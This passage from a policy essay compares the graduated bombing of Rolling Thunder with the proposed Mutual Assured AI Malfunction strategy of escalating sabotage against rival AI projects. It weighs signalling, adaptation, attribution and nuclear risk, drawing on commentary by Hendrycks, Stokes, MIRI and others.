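These conditions also affect how quickly a government escalates its bombing. Pape observes that governments rarely escalate slowly unless political limits stop them from doing more. In Vietnam, China's proximity made Johnson hold back, ruled out an invasion of the North and kept supplies coming in. Gradual campaigns could therefore have a poor record even if the slow pace did no harm, because governments tend to choose them in the wars where coercion is hardest. NATO went slowly in Kosovo largely because its members had trouble agreeing on anything stronger.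 But no nearby great power was ready to fight for Serbia, so the allies could threaten to invade once they hardened their position.

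## What does the case suggest about escalating attacks on a rival's AI program?

In 2025 three American writers proposed that governments deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. The attacks would begin with covert interference and could escalate to air strikes. This plan is similar enough to graduated pressure to make Rolling Thunder a useful comparison. The Vietnam evidence suggests that small early attacks would give a rival time to protect itself and would be easy to misread. It is less useful for judging whether attacks could delay an AI project, because Johnson needed North Vietnam's leaders to change their minds, while sabotage may delay a project without the rival's agreement.

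### The MAIM ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company. They were worried about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled such a system might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everybody. They therefore expected rivals to disable any project that seemed likely to get there first, and listed the means in order of severity:

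| Step | What the attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read AI developers' messages; spy on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a trained model; quietly degrade the training of a new one; make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; delete code |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that supply them |
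| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres at once; threaten things unrelated to AI |

"Superintelligence Strategy" says physical attacks would probably be unnecessary and urges states to develop better cyberattacks to avoid them. It also recommends that every government know the ladder of escalation in advance. A government that knows its rivals are ready to sabotage a dangerous project may decide not to start one, and is less likely to mistake a cyberattack for the beginning of a war. States would also build their data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them.

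Hendrycks and his co-authors compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence and with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The parallels with Vietnam drawn here are inferences from the history, not from the debate over MAIM. But parts of the case for MAIM closely resemble the views of Johnson's civilian advisers in 1964. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) advise states facing a determined rival to "apply escalating interventions to communicate rising discomfort" and to show that they are willing to go further.

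### A proposed exercise and its headlines

The idea of attacking a rival's data centres reached a wider public through *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, worked on national security under President Obama. He assumed for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks, was imminent or already existed. One of his nine recommendations was that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

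Stokes discussed sabotage and military strikes as possible interventions. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

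At an online event on 3 September, Stokes went a little further, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. That still falls short of demanding the bombing, which is how the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented his position.

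Chinese commentators objected to the idea of strikes. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, acknowledged that a think-tank report was not government policy, but complained that discussing strikes so openly would poison the atmosphere. Hu Xijin, a former editor in China's state media, warned that China would answer an attack on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland, according to 三立新聞網's Taiwanese report *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. None of these people spoke for a government, but a proposal for an exercise had quickly drawn a threat of retaliation.

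The exercise would not be very unusual. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of AGI crisis exercises at RAND, a research organisation, in which someone plays the national security adviser. The Vietnam precedent is discouraging because Washington went ahead with the bombing despite the results of the SIGMA war games. An exercise on China would be more useful if officials decided beforehand what result would persuade them not to intervene.

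### Time to adapt

North Vietnam used the slow start of Rolling Thunder to bury its fuel and build up its air defences. An AI developer could use the lower steps of the MAIM ladder in a similar way. A cyberattack can reveal the software flaw it exploited, which the developer can then fix. Attacks would also strengthen the case for spending more on protection. Even without such attacks, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called for $2 billion in cyber and physical defences for American data centres by 2030.

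Karl Mueller, one of the critics of Pape's choice of cases, considers the problem from the target's side in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He describes three ways for a state to avert a preventive attack, which is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later:

- **Protect and preempt:** hide, harden or duplicate the likely targets, or strike first at the means of attacking them.
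- **Threaten and respond:** make the attack too costly by promising to retaliate.
- **Reassure and reward:** make the attack seem unnecessary, for example through openness or shared technology.

Hanoi relied heavily on protection, which was fairly cheap. Protecting an AI industry would be harder. Mueller points out that an attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, power lines, software or researchers, so a state that defends most of them may gain little. Security measures also slow the work they protect.

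The largest sites would be especially hard to hide or bury. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Developers might instead spread a model's training across many sites. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists both burying sites and spreading out training among the reasons sabotage might fail, but also notes that computing is currently very centralised and that defending it could take long enough for the rival to catch up.

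As a hypothetical example, if each attack sets a project back six months and the attacker can launch one every six months, the project never finishes. But if the developers learn from each attack, so that the next one delays them half as long, the delays are 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and never total more than 12 months however long the attacks continue. Small warning attacks work especially poorly in these conditions, because the developers learn from them while losing little time.

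Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival forced to protect its project has less to spend on research. They also think that a rival that hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate will have confirmed its belligerent intentions. The point about cost is reasonable, but the inference about intentions is dangerous. North Vietnam buried its fuel tanks because it expected the Americans to bomb them. A government that treats such self-protection as proof of aggression could escalate in response to fears that its own attacks had caused.

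### What would giving in save?

Washington spared the factories around Hanoi so that North Vietnam would have something to lose. On MAIM's escalation ladder, the data centres that an attacker has not yet struck serve the same purpose. But they may be worth little to a state that gives in. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI development as by having rivals sabotage it, since the programme is gone either way. A government that believes this might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

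The objection is weaker if the attacker demands less. Large data centres also run ordinary AI services, and a state that gave up only the most dangerous research could keep those. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use inspections to help distinguish that research from ordinary services. But the target would have to trust the attacker to leave the ordinary services alone, and the same data centre might be able to support both.

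The top step of the ladder also allows an attacker to threaten things unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that this would turn a denial strategy into a punishment strategy, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. MIRI, which favours stopping advanced AI development at an earlier stage, doubts that sabotage alone could guarantee a project's failure, so it thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on broader threats. Pape's comparison of air campaigns gives little reason to expect conventional punishment to work on a government that cares deeply about the outcome.

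### Would the rival understand the message?

McNaughton concluded in 1966 that persuading Hanoi and cutting its supplies required different kinds of bombing. Covert sabotage involves a similar conflict between hiding the attack and sending a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training an AI model are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which helps an attacker hide. But developers who mistake the sabotage for a bug have not received a warning. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Mueller, observes that when a military system fails, its owner may not know whether to blame an enemy or itself. North Vietnam seems to have been similarly slow to notice the first American raids in Laos.

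Even a government that recognises sabotage may not know who is responsible. Delaney imagines China covertly hiring American criminals to cut cables or damage power connections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever is behind it. This may be true before the project starts, but once the attacks have begun, a government cannot negotiate with an attacker it has not identified, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

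A rival could also misread the timing of an attack. An intelligence agency with access to a rival's computers would be as reluctant to postpone an attack as American commanders were to postpone raids in good weather, since the rival might at any time repair the flaw that allowed access. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. An operation approved months earlier could damage a Chinese data centre in the week those representatives met, much as the raids near Hanoi coincided with the Marigold contact in December 1966.

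Hendrycks and Khoja suggest treating fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human help, as the red line that would provoke an attack. They don't think the line has to be exact. Rivals can clarify it by talking, and if that fails, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". Delaney also lists this signalling among the arguments for MAIM, and adds that escalating step by step could show a sceptical rival that the attacker is serious.

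MIRI objects that AI takes over research gradually, so no single moment clearly justifies an attack, and foreign governments have to judge progress from outside. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them.

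Rolling Thunder partly supports both sides. North Vietnam's leaders could not reliably read the finer signals, but they understood the main threat and fought on anyway. Publishing the ladder in advance could therefore help prevent an accidental war without making a rival more willing to stop.

### Stakes and demands

Hanoi had more at stake in South Vietnam than Washington did. MAIM is based on the assumption that a state that loses the race to superintelligence may lose its independence or existence. Leaders who believe this will be very reluctant to give up a project because of sabotage, and MIRI doubts that the threat of delay alone would stop them. But the attacker would have just as much at stake, so its rival could not count on it to lose interest, as Hanoi counted on the American public to do.

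Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the attacker, and gives rough odds for each:

- China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to end its rule or its standing as a great power (70 per cent).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If both of these are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

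Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, and the calculation treats them as largely independent. Rolling Thunder's planners misjudged the last of the three in Hanoi's case. Delaney argues that most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world, but he recognises that leaders might refuse to "submit" because it would look weak.

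A state worried about superintelligence could make a demand that is much easier to accept than Johnson's. Johnson asked Hanoi to abandon its war aims, while this state could offer to limit its own research in return. Delaney thinks that such an offer would make the Americans more willing to slow down, and that China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

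Leaders' beliefs about AGI could also lower the stakes. Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state disarm or safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power. If leaders agreed with him, they would have less reason to attack a rival's project or go to any lengths to defend their own. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, although he expects companies seeking investment to do so.

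### Supplies from abroad

North Vietnam's allies sent it far more than the bombing destroyed. A damaged AI project might have no one to resupply it, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja judge that powerful states could block the supply chains for months or years.

A country whose AI program is attacked might even depend on the attacker for replacement parts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the same report predicts that deliveries of Chinese generators and transformers will slow as China diverts them to its own sites. That would make replacing damaged equipment much harder than it was for Hanoi, which did not have to buy its trucks from the United States.

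A trained model is easier to replace than the machines that run it, because developers can keep copies. MIRI notes that if someone sabotages a training run, the developers can restart from an earlier version. They would lose some work, but perhaps not very much.

### Delay without consent

The most important difference from Vietnam is that destroying a data centre can directly achieve part of what the attacker wants. Bombing the Thai Nguyen steel works did almost nothing to stop the war in the South, so it was useful only if it frightened Hanoi. A state that loses its main computing site cannot use it to train a model, whatever its leaders decide. If the attacker wants only six months to catch up or negotiate, it may gain that time without any concession from its rival.

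The targets in an AI program are also unusually concentrated. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes planned American sites including an eleven-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one covering 13,000 acres in Montana. The guerrillas in South Vietnam could fight on with a few truckloads of supplies a day, whereas a leading AI project needs an enormous amount of power and equipment that it cannot quickly move or hide.

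MIRI expects less from sabotage. It estimates that Stuxnet, usually considered a success, affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Data-centre operators might notice a similar attack and turn off the power before it spread. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but neither sabotage nor strikes ever halted development.

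The essay notes that this is a small sample, and such exercises have the same weakness as the SIGMA games, in which Americans played Hanoi. A lasting slowdown would still be a better result than Rolling Thunder achieved. It could be enough for a government trying to gain time for inspections or a treaty, but not for one that needed to stop its rival permanently.

MAIM's supporters can also fairly argue that they want to deter a project, while Johnson was trying to reverse a policy. Schelling thought deterrence was easier. A government that has not started something can leave it alone without admitting that anyone forced it to. But this difference from Rolling Thunder is greatest before any attack and shrinks with each one. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most leading AI companies are planning for automated AI research. By the time a rival attacked, the target might have spent years and vast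 sums on the project, and its leaders would have to back down while under attack.

### A target with nuclear weapons

An attacker worried about giving its rival time to adapt might prefer to start with a heavy attack, as the Joint Chiefs wanted to do in 1965. Such an attack on China or the United States would be far more dangerous than bombing North Vietnam was, because the target itself could respond with nuclear weapons.

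Mueller thinks American and Chinese nuclear forces do much to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. Smaller or more ambiguous attacks carry less risk of nuclear retaliation, but neither side can be sure which attacks would provoke it. Fearon goes further and argues that a nuclear state can resist any kind of coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war, if the matter is important enough.

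In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes show that a state at war may treat commercial data centres as targets and can reach them with conventional weapons. They also fit Mueller's warning that AI facilities could come under attack in wars unrelated to AI. They are weak evidence about MAIM, because Iran was already at war and neither host country had nuclear weapons. A government that carried out the same kind of strike on China in peacetime would be starting the fighting, against an opponent able to destroy its cities.

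That danger would tend to keep attackers at the lower levels of escalation, where a rival has the most time to adapt and the most trouble telling what an attack means. The rival might also conclude that the attackers would never dare escalate further. Le Duan made a similar bet about the Americans in 1965 and was largely right, but a Chinese or American leader who bet wrong could face a nuclear war.
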